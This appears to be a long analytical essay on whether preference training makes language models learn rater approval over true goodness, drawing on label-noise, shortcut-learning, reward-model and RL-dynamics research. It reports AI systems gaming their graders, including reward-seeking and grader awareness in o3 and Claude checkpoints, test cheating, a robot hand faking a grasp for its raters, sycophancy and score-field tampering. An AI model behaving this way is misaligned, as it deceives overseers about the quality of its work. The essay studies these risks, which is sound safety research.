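The 2025 paper studies functions that take seven binary digits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ such functions. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the inputs until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the remaining inputs. The networks did far better than chance when the true function was simple.

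The number of functions roughly doubles with each bit of complexity, so a function picked at random is almost always complex. In an ordinary network, the probability of each function falls about as fast as the number of functions rises, and the two effects cancel. Starting the networks with much larger random weights weakened this bias towards simplicity. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average one, but the complex functions were so numerous that they held most of the probability between them, and the networks generalised much worse on simple targets. Developers can therefore change how heavily complexity counts against a hypothesis by choosing the size of the initial weights.

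### How closely training follows the Bayesian prediction

To see whether training preserves this preference, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by the chance that functions at that level would fit the training labels. They compared the result with the functions learned in 1,000 training runs. The prediction matched the main pattern for three target functions and several training set sizes.

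Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues had earlier made the comparison function by function on more realistic data, in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same examples, each from a different random start, and counted how often each function turned up. A function here is one particular set of answers on the test examples. They separately estimated each function's Bayesian posterior probability, which is how often it would turn up if one drew parameters at random and kept only the draws that fit the training data. The two frequencies agreed closely for several kinds of network and for datasets that included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. The posterior probabilities spanned hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training nearly always found functions from the tiny group with the highest probabilities.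 Changing the optimiser or the batch size made small but measurable differences.

Similarly, the more recent *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) reports support for the idea that learning is a form of compression, based on networks whose weights can take only two values.

However, both Mingard papers consider only functions that match every training label. They show that networks favour the simplest of these functions, but not how many labels a network will get wrong in exchange for a simpler one. The break-even count depends on that number. One test in the 2025 paper uses 1,000 digit images with 25% or 50% of the labels corrupted, but the networks train until they match all the wrong labels too. A learner trained that far would reproduce every rater error, random or systematic, and the two kinds would differ only in their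 effect on new examples.

Training may also trade fit against simplicity at a rate other than one to one. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), gradient descent would sample from a Bayesian posterior if the noise in its steps were constant and equal in every direction, and if its temperature were 1. The temperature rises with the noise, which depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size. At a temperature of 2, each label would count about half as much relative to differences in complexity, so the break-even number of conflict pairs would double. This adjustment is approximate because real gradient noise is less uniform.

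Preference training also starts from a pretrained model, whose prior reflects everything it has learned from text, whereas these networks started from random parameters. Mingard and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that optimisation adds to the initial preference for simplicity. Their results make it reasonable to expect some trade-off between simplicity and fit in preference training, but they do not measure the difference in complexity between approval and goodness.

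### A complexity penalty that grows with the data

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, describes the trade-off for networks that do not fit the data perfectly. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply it to alignment. Instead of single functions, the theory compares regions of parameter space, each containing one solution and the nearby settings that do almost the same thing. The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of its unnormalised posterior probability, so a lower free energy means a more probable region. For a region around a solution $u$ and a dataset of $n$ examples, it is approximately

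$$F_n(u) \approx n\,\ell_n(u) + \lambda(u) \log n$$

The first term, the average loss $\ell_n$ times the number of examples, is the length of the labels in the two-part message. The second term is a penalty for complexity. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ is low when many nearby settings work about as well as $u$, meaning the solution lies in a broad basin. In a model where every parameter matters, $\lambda$ equals half the number of parameters. Networks have many redundant parameters, so their coefficients are usually much lower.

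The penalty grows with $n$ because more data determine each parameter more precisely, which leaves a smaller share of settings that still fit. Writing $\Delta\lambda$ for the coefficient of approval minus that of goodness, the break-even count becomes

$$k^{*} = \frac{\Delta + \Delta\lambda \log_2 n}{(2q-1)\,w}$$

where $\Delta$ now covers only the part of the cost gap that doesn't depend on the data, such as the length of a pointer. If both targets are pointers to concepts the model already has, with nothing left to adjust, $\Delta\lambda$ is close to zero and the original formula returns.

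The table assumes that $\Delta$ is zero and $\Delta\lambda$ is 60, roughly what 120 extra parameters would add in a model without redundancy. These values give a penalty of about 1,000 bits at 100,000 comparisons, close to the penalties in the earlier examples.

| Comparisons | Penalty on approval | Break-even count, noisy raters | Break-even count, consistent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 797 bits | 1,006 | 123 |
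| 100,000 | 997 bits | 1,258 | 153 |
| 1 million | 1,196 bits | 1,509 | 184 |
| 1 billion | 1,794 bits | 2,264 | 276 |

The break-even number now rises slowly with the amount of data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only half. If conflict pairs stay at 0.1% of the data and raters are noisy, training starts to favour approval at about 1.56 million comparisons, instead of the 1.26 million that a fixed 1,000-bit gap gives. If conflict pairs are 1% of the data, the switch comes only about 2,000 comparisons later than it would with the fixed gap.

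The earlier conclusion that flawless agreed pairs never help goodness holds only when the penalty on approval is fixed. When the penalty grows with the dataset, adding 900,000 of these pairs to a dataset of 100,000 raises it by 199 bits, enough to offset about 250 conflict pairs from noisy raters. But this works only if the agreed pairs help to determine approval's extra parameters. If those parameters affect predictions only on conflict pairs, the penalty depends on the number of conflict pairs, and adding agreed pairs doesn't raise it.

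Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about a different case, in which the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly but a simpler behaviour follows the specification most of the time. Below a certain amount of data, the posterior favours the simpler behaviour even though it fits worse, so a perfect specification would not be enough. With enough data, the posterior favours the intended behaviour.

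When raters make systematic errors, developers have literally asked for approval rather than goodness. The mechanism Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe would then help developers as long as goodness is the simpler target. But a rule such as "prefer the longer answer" may be simpler than either, and with little data, training could favour it over both. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also warn that developers often compress trained models to run them on phones or robots, and that compression gives up some fit for simplicity, which could bring such shortcuts back.

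The theory describes Bayesian inference, and the researchers acknowledge that gradient descent may not find the most probable parameters. They cite a 2025 experiment by Carroll and others as evidence that gradient descent behaves similarly. In that experiment, small transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. They first moved towards a general method with a lower estimated coefficient, then settled on memorised solutions with a higher one. More training steps had an effect similar to more data in the formula. If that holds for preference training, stopping early would favour the simpler target.

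### Training on mostly wrong labels

The best-known evidence that networks tolerate rater mistakes comes from image classification. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for each clean one. At that ratio, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, including those right by chance, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. A convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, still classified 91% of clean test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one.

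This is how a Bayesian learner would treat random errors, and the amount of clean data the network needed even allows a rough check on the exchange rate. With $\alpha$ random labels per clean label and ten digits, the correct digit receives on average one more label per clean example than any given wrong digit. A Bayesian learner that knew the noise rate would value that extra label at

$$\log_2\left(1 + \frac{10}{\alpha}\right)$$

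bits. This is 1 bit when $\alpha$ is 10 and 0.26 bits when $\alpha$ is 50. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels in the first case and 10,000 in the second, which comes to about 2,000 and 2,600 bits of evidence. An ideal learner would have needed the same number of bits both times, so the network lost some efficiency as the noise rose, but not much.

Rolnick and colleagues explain the result by what happens within a training batch. The random labels push the parameters in different directions and their effects mostly cancel, leaving a small push from the clean labels. Larger batches therefore help, as do adjustments to the learning rate.

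They also tried structured noise, in which some wrong labels were more common than others. With 20 noisy labels for every clean one, they made a particular wrong digit steadily more likely, until it was as common as the correct digit. They ran three versions, in which the wrong digit was the one that networks most often confused with the correct digit, the one that networks least often confused with it, or one chosen at random. In all three, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise as long as the correct digit was even slightly more common than the wrong one. It fell sharply only when the two were about equally common.

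### What the label-noise result implies for human feedback

People who debate AI risk have drawn opposite conclusions from this experiment. Optimists doubt that biased human ratings would lead to catastrophe, since biased labels barely reduce a classifier's accuracy. "Label a one as a seven a third of the time" is the kind of short, predictable error that Yudkowsky warned about. The optimists argue that if such errors were as harmful as he suggested, performance should have declined steadily as they became more common, but it hardly changed.

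Critics reply that the experiment's accuracy scores don't show what the network learned. A classifier gives every digit a probability, but its accuracy depends only on which digit gets the highest. If 20% of the ones in the training data were labelled "seven", the network would learn to give "seven" a probability of about 20% when shown a one. It would still answer "one", and so score as though it had ignored the errors. Its answers would change only when the wrong label became the most common label for that digit, which is the point where accuracy collapsed in the experiment.

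Optimists counter that, on this explanation, accuracy should stay flat until the collapse. In ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, accuracy fell well before random labels could outnumber the correct label for any image. This was probably because there was too little clean data. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks learned poorly below a minimum amount of clean data, which differed for each noise level. If so, the noise did reduce accuracy, but the fall is not evidence that the networks had learned the errors.

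The critics are right about what the experiment can show. In the break-even formula, conflict pairs favour approval only if raters choose the worse response more than half the time. Rolnick and colleagues never let a wrong label become more common than the correct one, so they tested only cases where the formula also predicts that the correct answer wins. Their results fit Yudkowsky's argument and the Bayesian calculation equally well.

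The noise also depended only on the digit, not on the individual image, whereas human errors usually depend on the particular case. If 5% of ones had a long top stroke and raters labelled all of these as sevens, "one" would still be by far the most common label for a one, but a network could learn the exception because the stroke is visible in the image. Raters who choose Luganville over Port Vila follow this pattern, since they may judge most answers well and go wrong mainly when the false answer sounds confident.

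The arrangement of errors matters as much as their number. Suppose one deck of cards contains only zeros and another only ones, and someone swaps a third of the cards between them. If the swapped cards are chosen at random, a learner that sees the mixed decks does best to guess "zero" for every card in the first deck, and is then right about every card in the original. If the swapped cards are always in every third place, the learner does best to guess "one" there, and gets a third of the original deck wrong, even though the error rate is the same.

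### Shortcuts and counterexamples

The closest test of the trade-off uses rules that agree on most examples but differ in how easily a model can learn them. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) gave models training data in which an imperfect shortcut nearly always agreed with a rule that fit every label. They then added examples on which the two disagreed and measured how many it took for a model to stop relying on the shortcut.

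In preference training, the counterexamples correspond to conflict pairs, and the rule that fits every label corresponds to approval. The shortcut corresponds to goodness if goodness is the simpler of the two. The shortcut is the mistake in these experiments, but that does not undermine the comparison, because training does not depend on which rule developers want a model to learn.

The first experiments used a small network and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the number 2 appeared. When the accurate rule was whether the number 1 appeared, which is equally easy, the network learned it once 200 sequences (0.1% of the data) were counterexamples to the shortcut. When the accurate rule was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network failed to learn it even with a large share of counterexamples.

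The researchers measured ease of learning in bits, as the description length of a feature's labels given the model's representation of the input. A feature that a network learns quickly needs few bits. The easy rule took about 290 bits and the hard one about 398,000. These figures rank the rules well, but they cannot be used directly as prior penalties in the break-even formula. Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels without a model takes only 200,000 bits, and the hard rule exceeded this because the networks overfitted when they had seen only part of the data.

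Lovering and colleagues next tested pretrained language models on judging whether sentences were grammatical. In "No student who was wrong ever resigned", the word "ever" is acceptable because it falls within the scope of "No". A model could instead use the shortcut that any sentence with a negative word is grammatical, but this wrongly accepts "The student who was not wrong ever resigned". They tested 20 such pairs of a correct rule and a shortcut, each with about 2,000 training sentences, of which between 0% and 50% were counterexamples to the shortcut.

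For each pair, the researchers found the lowest share of counterexamples at which a model became almost perfect. The easier the accurate rule was relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that relative ease predicted the order perfectly. For most models, relative ease also predicted the outcome better than the difficulty of either rule alone, as we would expect if the difference between the rules is what matters. When the accurate rule was easier than the shortcut, models used it even without counterexamples, much as training would favour approval from the start if approval were simpler than goodness.

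These correlations support the direction of the trade-off but not its exact rate. The researchers note that they have not shown that ease of learning causes a model to use a feature. They varied the share of counterexamples while keeping the size of each dataset roughly fixed, so the results don't separate the effect of the share from that of the number. On that question, research on data poisoning in 2025 found that a near-constant number of consistent examples can instil a behaviour in a model whatever the size of its training set.

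A model can also keep a shortcut despite many counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues describe a version of BERT trained to predict whether one sentence implies another. It predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences contain the same words. Yet ten per cent of the training examples with this overlap contradicted the shortcut, and other research had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy. If goodness were as much easier to learn than approval as word overlap is than grammar, a model might still favour goodness when ten per cent of the relevant examples contradicted it.

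BERT and T5 are several generations old, and pretraining changes how easily a model can use one rule relative to another. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa on different amounts of text, then fine-tuned them on examples that a grammatical rule and a surface rule explained equally well. RoBERTa learned to represent the grammatical features early but favoured them over surface features only after abundant pretraining. Today's models are pretrained on far more text, so concepts that were once hard for a model to use may now be easy. That could apply to a concept of what raters like as well as to a concept of what is good. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found the same bias towards easily learned features in reinforcement learning.

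### Students that learn from weaker supervisors

In Lovering's experiments, the labels are always correct. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies what a capable model learns from a supervisor that makes mistakes. A small model labels the data, a larger model trains on those labels, and the researchers compare the larger model's answers with the correct ones. The setup is an analogy for people supervising a model more capable than they are.

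The larger student models generally did better than their supervisors, so they did not copy every mistake. Critics and defenders of human feedback disagree about how much they copied. On one critic's rough reading of the results for language tasks, the supervisor was right 60% of the time, and the student agreed with about 90% of its correct labels and about 70% of its wrong ones. The student would then be wrong on 34% of all questions and would repeat the supervisor's error on 28% of all questions.

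Not all of that 28% is copying, though. Some questions are hard for both models, and the student might have got them wrong even with perfect labels. Two models of similar size make many of the same mistakes without learning them from each other. Larger students also agreed with fewer of their supervisor's errors. We would expect the opposite if greater capability mainly made models better at imitating mistakes.

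A synthetic experiment in the paper's appendix separates the two kinds of error more cleanly. When the supervisor's errors were very easy for the student to simulate, the student did not do much better than its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have been copying errors. The paper concludes that a student with enough data should be able to average out completely unpredictable errors and do much better than its supervisor.

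The Bayesian calculation predicts this pattern, which limits how far the encouraging main results apply to human raters. A small model's mistakes may be idiosyncratic and hard for a larger model to predict, but human mistakes are common in the text that language models learn from, so a pretrained model has had far more training in predicting them.

The prior matters here too. Harris and colleagues found that students recovered the truth more reliably if they had first trained on unlabelled text related to the task. They take this as evidence that a model can correct its supervisor's errors when its existing concepts make the intended rule look simpler than the supervisor's misreading of it. In the formula's terms, the extra training had made the true concept simpler to learn before the students saw any labels.

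Their own 2026 experiment on political writing tested systematic errors that came from several directions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on articles written from four editorial positions, two progressive and two conservative. They then asked it to write on the same topics from opposing points of view, and had another language model judge whether it treated the two sides evenly. The original model was even-handed 82.0% of the time, and the fine-tuned one 49.8%. The opposite slants did not cancel out the way random errors do. Every article was slanted, so the training data contained no examples of balanced writing.

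When each article came with a label that accurately described its slant, and the researchers asked for unbiased writing at the end, even-handedness rose to 64.8%. With shuffled labels it was 49.4%, so the gain came from the labels' content rather than the extra text. If the cause of an error is visible in the training data, a model can partly separate the error from the behaviour it is learning. The judge was from the same model family as the model that wrote the articles, which may have affected the scores. The researchers treat the result as evidence of the effect's direction rather than a measurement of its size.

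## How reward models and reinforcement learning change the count

The networks in those experiments learned directly from labels. In the usual form of preference training, the policy learns only from the reward model's scores. A rater's mistake therefore reaches the policy only if the reward model has learned it, and the reward model can change how often the mistake occurs and how consistent it is.

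### From a few hundred errors to thousands

Suppose raters judge 100,000 comparisons, and in 400 of them the wrong answer sounds more confident than the right one. The raters favour confidence but slip 25% of the time, so they pick the wrong answer 300 times and the right one 100 times. Those labels give about 317 bits of evidence for a rule that favours confidence, well above the 60 bits such a rule required in the earlier examples, so the reward model learns it. The policy then writes a million pairs of responses, and in the same share of them, 4,000, the wrong answer sounds more confident. If the reward model applies its rule every time, it scores the wrong answer higher in all 4,000, whereas the raters chose the right answer in a quarter of their 400.

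The 4,000 rankings contain no new information about raters, since they all derive from the same 400 labels. But the policy learns what earns a high score, and the rankings are good evidence about that. A Bayesian learner that assumed a 1% slip rate would count them as about 26,500 bits of evidence.

With only 60 such pairs in the original dataset, the outcome reverses. They supply 48 bits, too few to justify the rule, so the reward model scores the right answer higher. The right answer then wins all 600 conflict pairs among the policy's million, and none of the raters' 45 errors reaches the policy. Real reward models may learn a weak bonus for confidence instead of none, which would make the switch less abrupt, but fitting a reward model still tends to remove rare errors and multiply common ones.

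In the earlier example with five common biases and fifty rare ones, corrected goodness led approval by 304 bits at 1,500 conflict pairs. A reward model that learned corrected goodness would pass on only the five common biases. If the policy has the same priors, those five can reduce the 1,000-bit prior gap by at most 300 bits, so corrected goodness leads by at least 700 bits. The lead then grows with further training, because the reward model prefers the better response where raters make the rare errors.

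When the dataset doubled, approval had a 92-bit advantage. A reward model that learned approval would reproduce all 55 biases consistently, and with enough samples each bias would be worth encoding as its own rule. Corrected goodness would then need 3,300 bits of rules, 2,300 more than the extra bits needed to specify approval. So a modest difference in the human data can become a large difference in what the policy learns, in either direction.

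### Less protection from noisy raters

In the break-even formula, random slips protected the simpler target, because a noisy rater's label is weak evidence. Some of that protection carries over to the reward model, which gives the confident answer a lead of 1.1 points if raters slip 25% of the time and 4.6 points if they slip 1% of the time. Whether the smaller lead also changes the policy less depends on the training algorithm.

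One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then usually divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses are confident, half are hesitant and all are otherwise equally good, the confident ones get an adjusted score of +1 and the hesitant ones −1. These scores are the same whether the confident responses' rewards are 1.1 points higher or 4.6 points higher, so the division removes the information about how reliably raters favoured confidence.

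Responses usually differ in other ways too, and a large difference in accuracy or style can outweigh a weak preference for confidence. The noise in human labels therefore protects goodness mainly when other differences also affect the score, and least when the policy is already uniformly competent and its responses differ only in how well they appeal to a bias.

### The policy writes its own conflict pairs

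A fixed dataset contains a fixed number of conflict pairs, but in reinforcement learning the number depends on what the policy currently writes. Suppose the policy names Luganville as the capital of Vanuatu in a share $\pi$ of its responses and Port Vila in the rest. Two responses drawn at random form a conflict pair with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$, which is about 2% when the policy gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, 18% at 10%, and 50% at half the time. If the reward model favours Luganville, each update makes that answer more common, which produces more conflict pairs for the next update until $\pi$ reaches one half. Conflict pairs become rare again only once the policy nearly always gives the wrong answer.

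*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to predict changes of this kind. It describes how the log-odds $L$ of a behaviour change during GRPO:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $\kappa\eta$ is a learning constant for the training recipe, and $g$ is the behaviour's reward advantage over the alternatives, in standard deviations within the group. The factor $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is the chance that two responses differ in the behaviour, so the equation resembles the Bayesian sum, in which each conflict pair adds to the log-odds. But $L$ is the log-odds that the policy *behaves* a certain way, and several different aims could produce that behaviour.

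The report's developers fitted the constant to one run and reused it for others. They found that a behaviour's prevalence before reinforcement learning was predictive, but predictions were more accurate when they combined it with the reward advantage.

The equation implies that a rare behaviour gets much more protection than a Bayesian prior would give it. The table assumes a constant reward advantage and compares how long different starting shares take to reach 50%:

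| Starting share of wrong answers | Conflict pairs at the start | Log-odds to make up | Training needed, relative to a 10% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9.96 bits | 76 times |
| 1% | 2% | 6.63 bits | 8.1 times |
| 10% | 18% | 3.17 bits | 1 |
| 25% | 37.5% | 1.58 bits | 0.37 times |

A Bayesian learner that received evidence at a steady rate would need only about twice as much evidence to overcome a starting probability of 1% as one of 10%. Under the equation, the 1% start takes eight times as much training, because a policy that rarely gives the wrong answer is rarely rewarded for it.

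Training cannot spread a behaviour that never appears. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small simulated policy whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. The researchers gave some actions an extra trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common during training when it tended to accompany high-quality actions, and rarer when it tended to accompany poor ones. If no available action had the trait, its frequency could not change, however closely it would have tracked the reward.

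That rule could protect against elaborate ways of fooling raters, which a policy may never happen to try. It offers little protection against confident mistakes and flattery, since both are common in the text models learn from. Thinking about the grader also seems too common for the rule to protect against it reliably. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

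### Selection for looking good

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre describes feedback on a model's own outputs as a form of adverse selection. Training discourages the misrepresentations that raters catch and reinforces the ones they miss, so over time only those that raters cannot detect remain. An accidental error can thus develop into something more like skilled deception.

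In a 2017 experiment, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using people's judgements of video clips. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters approved. The policy produced these clips itself, as the researchers had not put any like them in a dataset.

Tyre considers collecting all the ratings in advance, on descriptions of outcomes that the model did not write, and then training on a frozen reward model. The ratings would then no longer affect what raters see. But Tyre notes that the policy would learn to exploit the reward model much as it would have exploited the raters, so the change would not solve the problem.

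Retraining the reward model on new comparisons also changes which errors accumulate. A frozen reward model can overrate responses that no rater would like. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, found that heavily optimised summaries sometimes contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Raters can see that something is wrong with these, so if developers collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses, the reward model stops favouring them. New comparisons don't correct the scores of answers that raters wrongly like. Each round therefore brings the scores closer to what raters approve of, and the remaining errors increasingly favour approval over goodness.

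How bad this gets depends partly on how much of a high score reflects real quality. If quality and rater error are independent and bell-shaped, and quality has twice the standard deviation of error, then 80% of any gain in score from picking the highest-scoring responses is a gain in quality. This supports Tyre's reply that training on ratings reinforces some of what is actually good along with what merely looks good. But when every sampled answer is already correct, quality no longer varies, and the only way left to raise the score is to appeal to a bias.

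Wentworth would accept a reward model that is slightly off everywhere, but thinks human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations and that strong optimisation will reach them. Tyre objects that a proxy can also fail in familiar situations, recalling a target for pages read per day that led to lighter books. In the count, the failures Wentworth describes add new kinds of error, which favour approval, while those Tyre describes add more errors of a kind that one extra rule could cover.

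Developers may not notice from their usual measures that a model is learning shortcuts. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied four controlled environments in which models could learn shortcuts, such as overstating how sure they were of an answer or tampering with an exposed score field. In some cases the ordinary performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut spread. Some shortcuts also became harder to remove once the model had learned them.

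### What the penalty for departing from the pretrained model does

The penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point is called a KL penalty, and it grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of a reference model. The reference is typically the pretrained model after it has trained on example responses. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference*, explain that the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

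$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the reference model, $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expression has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood.

Take a reference model that answers Port Vila 90% of the time and Luganville 10%, and a reward model that learned to favour Luganville. The table gives the share of Luganville answers at the optimum:

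| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Noisy raters (1.1-point lead) | Consistent raters (4.6-point lead) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 53% |
| 1 | 25% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | Nearly 100% |

A strong penalty helps here, and it preserves some of the benefit of noisy labels. But it is a prior over responses, and the break-even formula needs a prior over targets, so the penalty can't be counted as part of the formula's cost gap. Two policies that assign the same probabilities to responses receive the same penalty, even if one aims at approval and the other follows a fixed rule favouring confidence.

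More data also affect the two priors differently. A prior over targets loses influence as conflict pairs accumulate, because the evidence adds up across prompts. The optimum above treats each prompt separately, so at $\beta = 0.5$, with noisy raters, the policy should answer Luganville half the time whether it trains on a thousand other questions or a million. The penalty keeps its influence as data grow, but it provides no way to infer from agreement across prompts what the raters were trying to reward. Any preference between targets has to come from the network generalising more easily in some ways than others.

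The penalty is also a poor filter for rare errors. Moving from 10% to 50% Luganville is a departure of about 0.74 bits from the reference model on that prompt. If 1% of prompts are like it, the average departure is 0.007 bits per prompt, so a limit on the average would barely constrain the change.

Optimists about preference training argue that staying close to a pretrained model rules out the most alarming strategies, such as threatening or bribing raters, because a normal assistant would hardly ever write such things. Critics reply that threats and bribes are bad ways to get high ratings anyway, and that pretraining makes the effective ways easier to find. Both seem right, but about different responses. The penalty for moving away from the reference model discourages responses that are improbable under that model, such as bribes, but not popular misconceptions. When the reference model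 makes the same mistake as the raters, the penalty helps preserve it.

Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty when training a model to summarise text. As they weakened it, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. This is good evidence that a penalty limits exploitation of the reward model, but much weaker evidence about the difference between approval and goodness, because the study measured success by human preference. A summary that fooled the raters would have counted as a good one.

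### Separating a goal from its proxy

Two studies of game-playing agents varied how often the intended goal and a proxy differed during training. In one, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a platform game with a coin at the right-hand end of every level. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Agents made this mistake less often the more training levels had the coin elsewhere.

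The reward always came from the coin, so the coin corresponds to what raters approve of, and the end of the level corresponds to a simpler target that usually coincides with it. Cases where the two differed moved the learner towards whatever earned the reward, as counterexamples do in supervised training.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, add a reason to doubt that the number of such cases is what matters. They analyse training that gets close to the maximum average reward without reaching it. An agent that pursues a proxy loses reward only on levels where the proxy and the goal differ. If those make up 0.5% of levels and all levels offer the same reward, the agent loses at most 0.5% of the available reward. Training that stops within 1% of the maximum could therefore leave the agent pursuing the proxy, whether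 it has seen a thousand levels or a billion.

This contradicts the break-even formula, in which any fixed share of conflict pairs eventually outweighs any fixed cost gap. The formula assumes that small losses accumulate until they force a change, whereas training to a tolerance never corrects losses below some level. If preference training works more like training to a tolerance, a low enough *rate* of systematic errors would keep it from favouring approval over goodness, even in a very large dataset. Real training probably falls between the two, since once a policy handles the common cases well, most of its remaining gradient comes from the rare ones.

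In one set of grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the proxy when few levels distinguished it from the intended goal. Methods that seek out levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward were more robust, though not in every case. They make these distinguishing levels more common in training. With human feedback, the same method could backfire. The prompts on which a good policy falls furthest short of the maximum score would include those where the reward model prefers a wrong answer, so concentrating on them would speed up the shift towards approval.

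### More training and more varied training

The o3 study examined a production training run rather than a game. In the honesty test, the late checkpoint's promise-breaking depended on what it believed its grader wanted. The researchers also measured three neutral choices of coding style at four points in training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law), and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

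When the grader's supposed preference conflicted with another authority's, later checkpoints followed the grader's more often. Their behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that they had simply learned the documents better. The researchers examined other explanations, including longer reasoning, and found none that explained the result. The increase was clear on short Python problems and the promise-breaking task, but smaller and mixed on two of the other main evaluations.

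This is suggestive but indirect evidence about approval and goodness. The grader was an automated process, the run had no safety training, and nobody varied the number of grading errors. A second experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives more direct evidence, because it used models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Cheating earns reward for work that is worse than it looks, so it resembles a conflict pair in which the rater picks the worse response. On one style choice, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

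The study also explains why the remedy that worked for the coin may fail here. An agent that always runs right loses reward when the coin moves. An agent that correctly predicts what its grader wants keeps its reward when developers add cases that separate the grader's old habits from good work, because it predicts what the grader wants in those cases too. Earlier, correct labels on conflict pairs counted as evidence against approval, but that holds only if the model aims for the approval of *ordinary* raters. If it aims for the approval of whoever assigns the reward, expert corrections fit that aim as well as they fit goodness.

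Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes one such trait, reward-seeking, more likely to emerge.

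That is plausible because if 10,000 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced by 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, it can be reinforced by only ten. A strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced by all 10,000 in both cases. For the same reason, approval beat corrected goodness when errors came in forty kinds instead of five. Differences in the amount or variety of training might also explain why vigji could not reproduce the o3 result in Olmo 3, but one negative result cannot establish that.

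Varied training gives a model more chances to learn what good work has in common across tasks, and aiming at goodness, like aiming at approval, works on almost every task. If the hypothesis is right, variety would therefore mainly weaken narrow habits, and systematic rater errors would determine which of the two aims earns more reward.

### A model that was already sycophantic

The arithmetic experiment by Harris and colleagues provides little evidence about that last step. They rewarded a model for agreeing with users' wrong answers. When no label described the evaluator, the rate of false agreement was 47.4% before training and 47.9% after. This result doesn't strongly support the conclusion that rewarding agreement did little harm, or that training failed to remove sycophancy.

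The starting model got 52.6% of the problems right and falsely agreed with the user on 47.4%. These add up to 100%, which suggests that all its errors were already false agreements. If roughly half the users' answers were wrong, the model was accepting nearly all the wrong ones, and training had almost no room to make it more sycophantic.

The rewards also gave the model little reason to change. When a user's answer was wrong, objecting earned 1 point and agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. If the researchers drew the values evenly from that range, agreeing also earned 1 point on average, so a model that could not tell which evaluator it faced had nothing to gain by switching. In the break-even formula, this is like half the labels on conflict pairs following approval, which leaves the balance unchanged.

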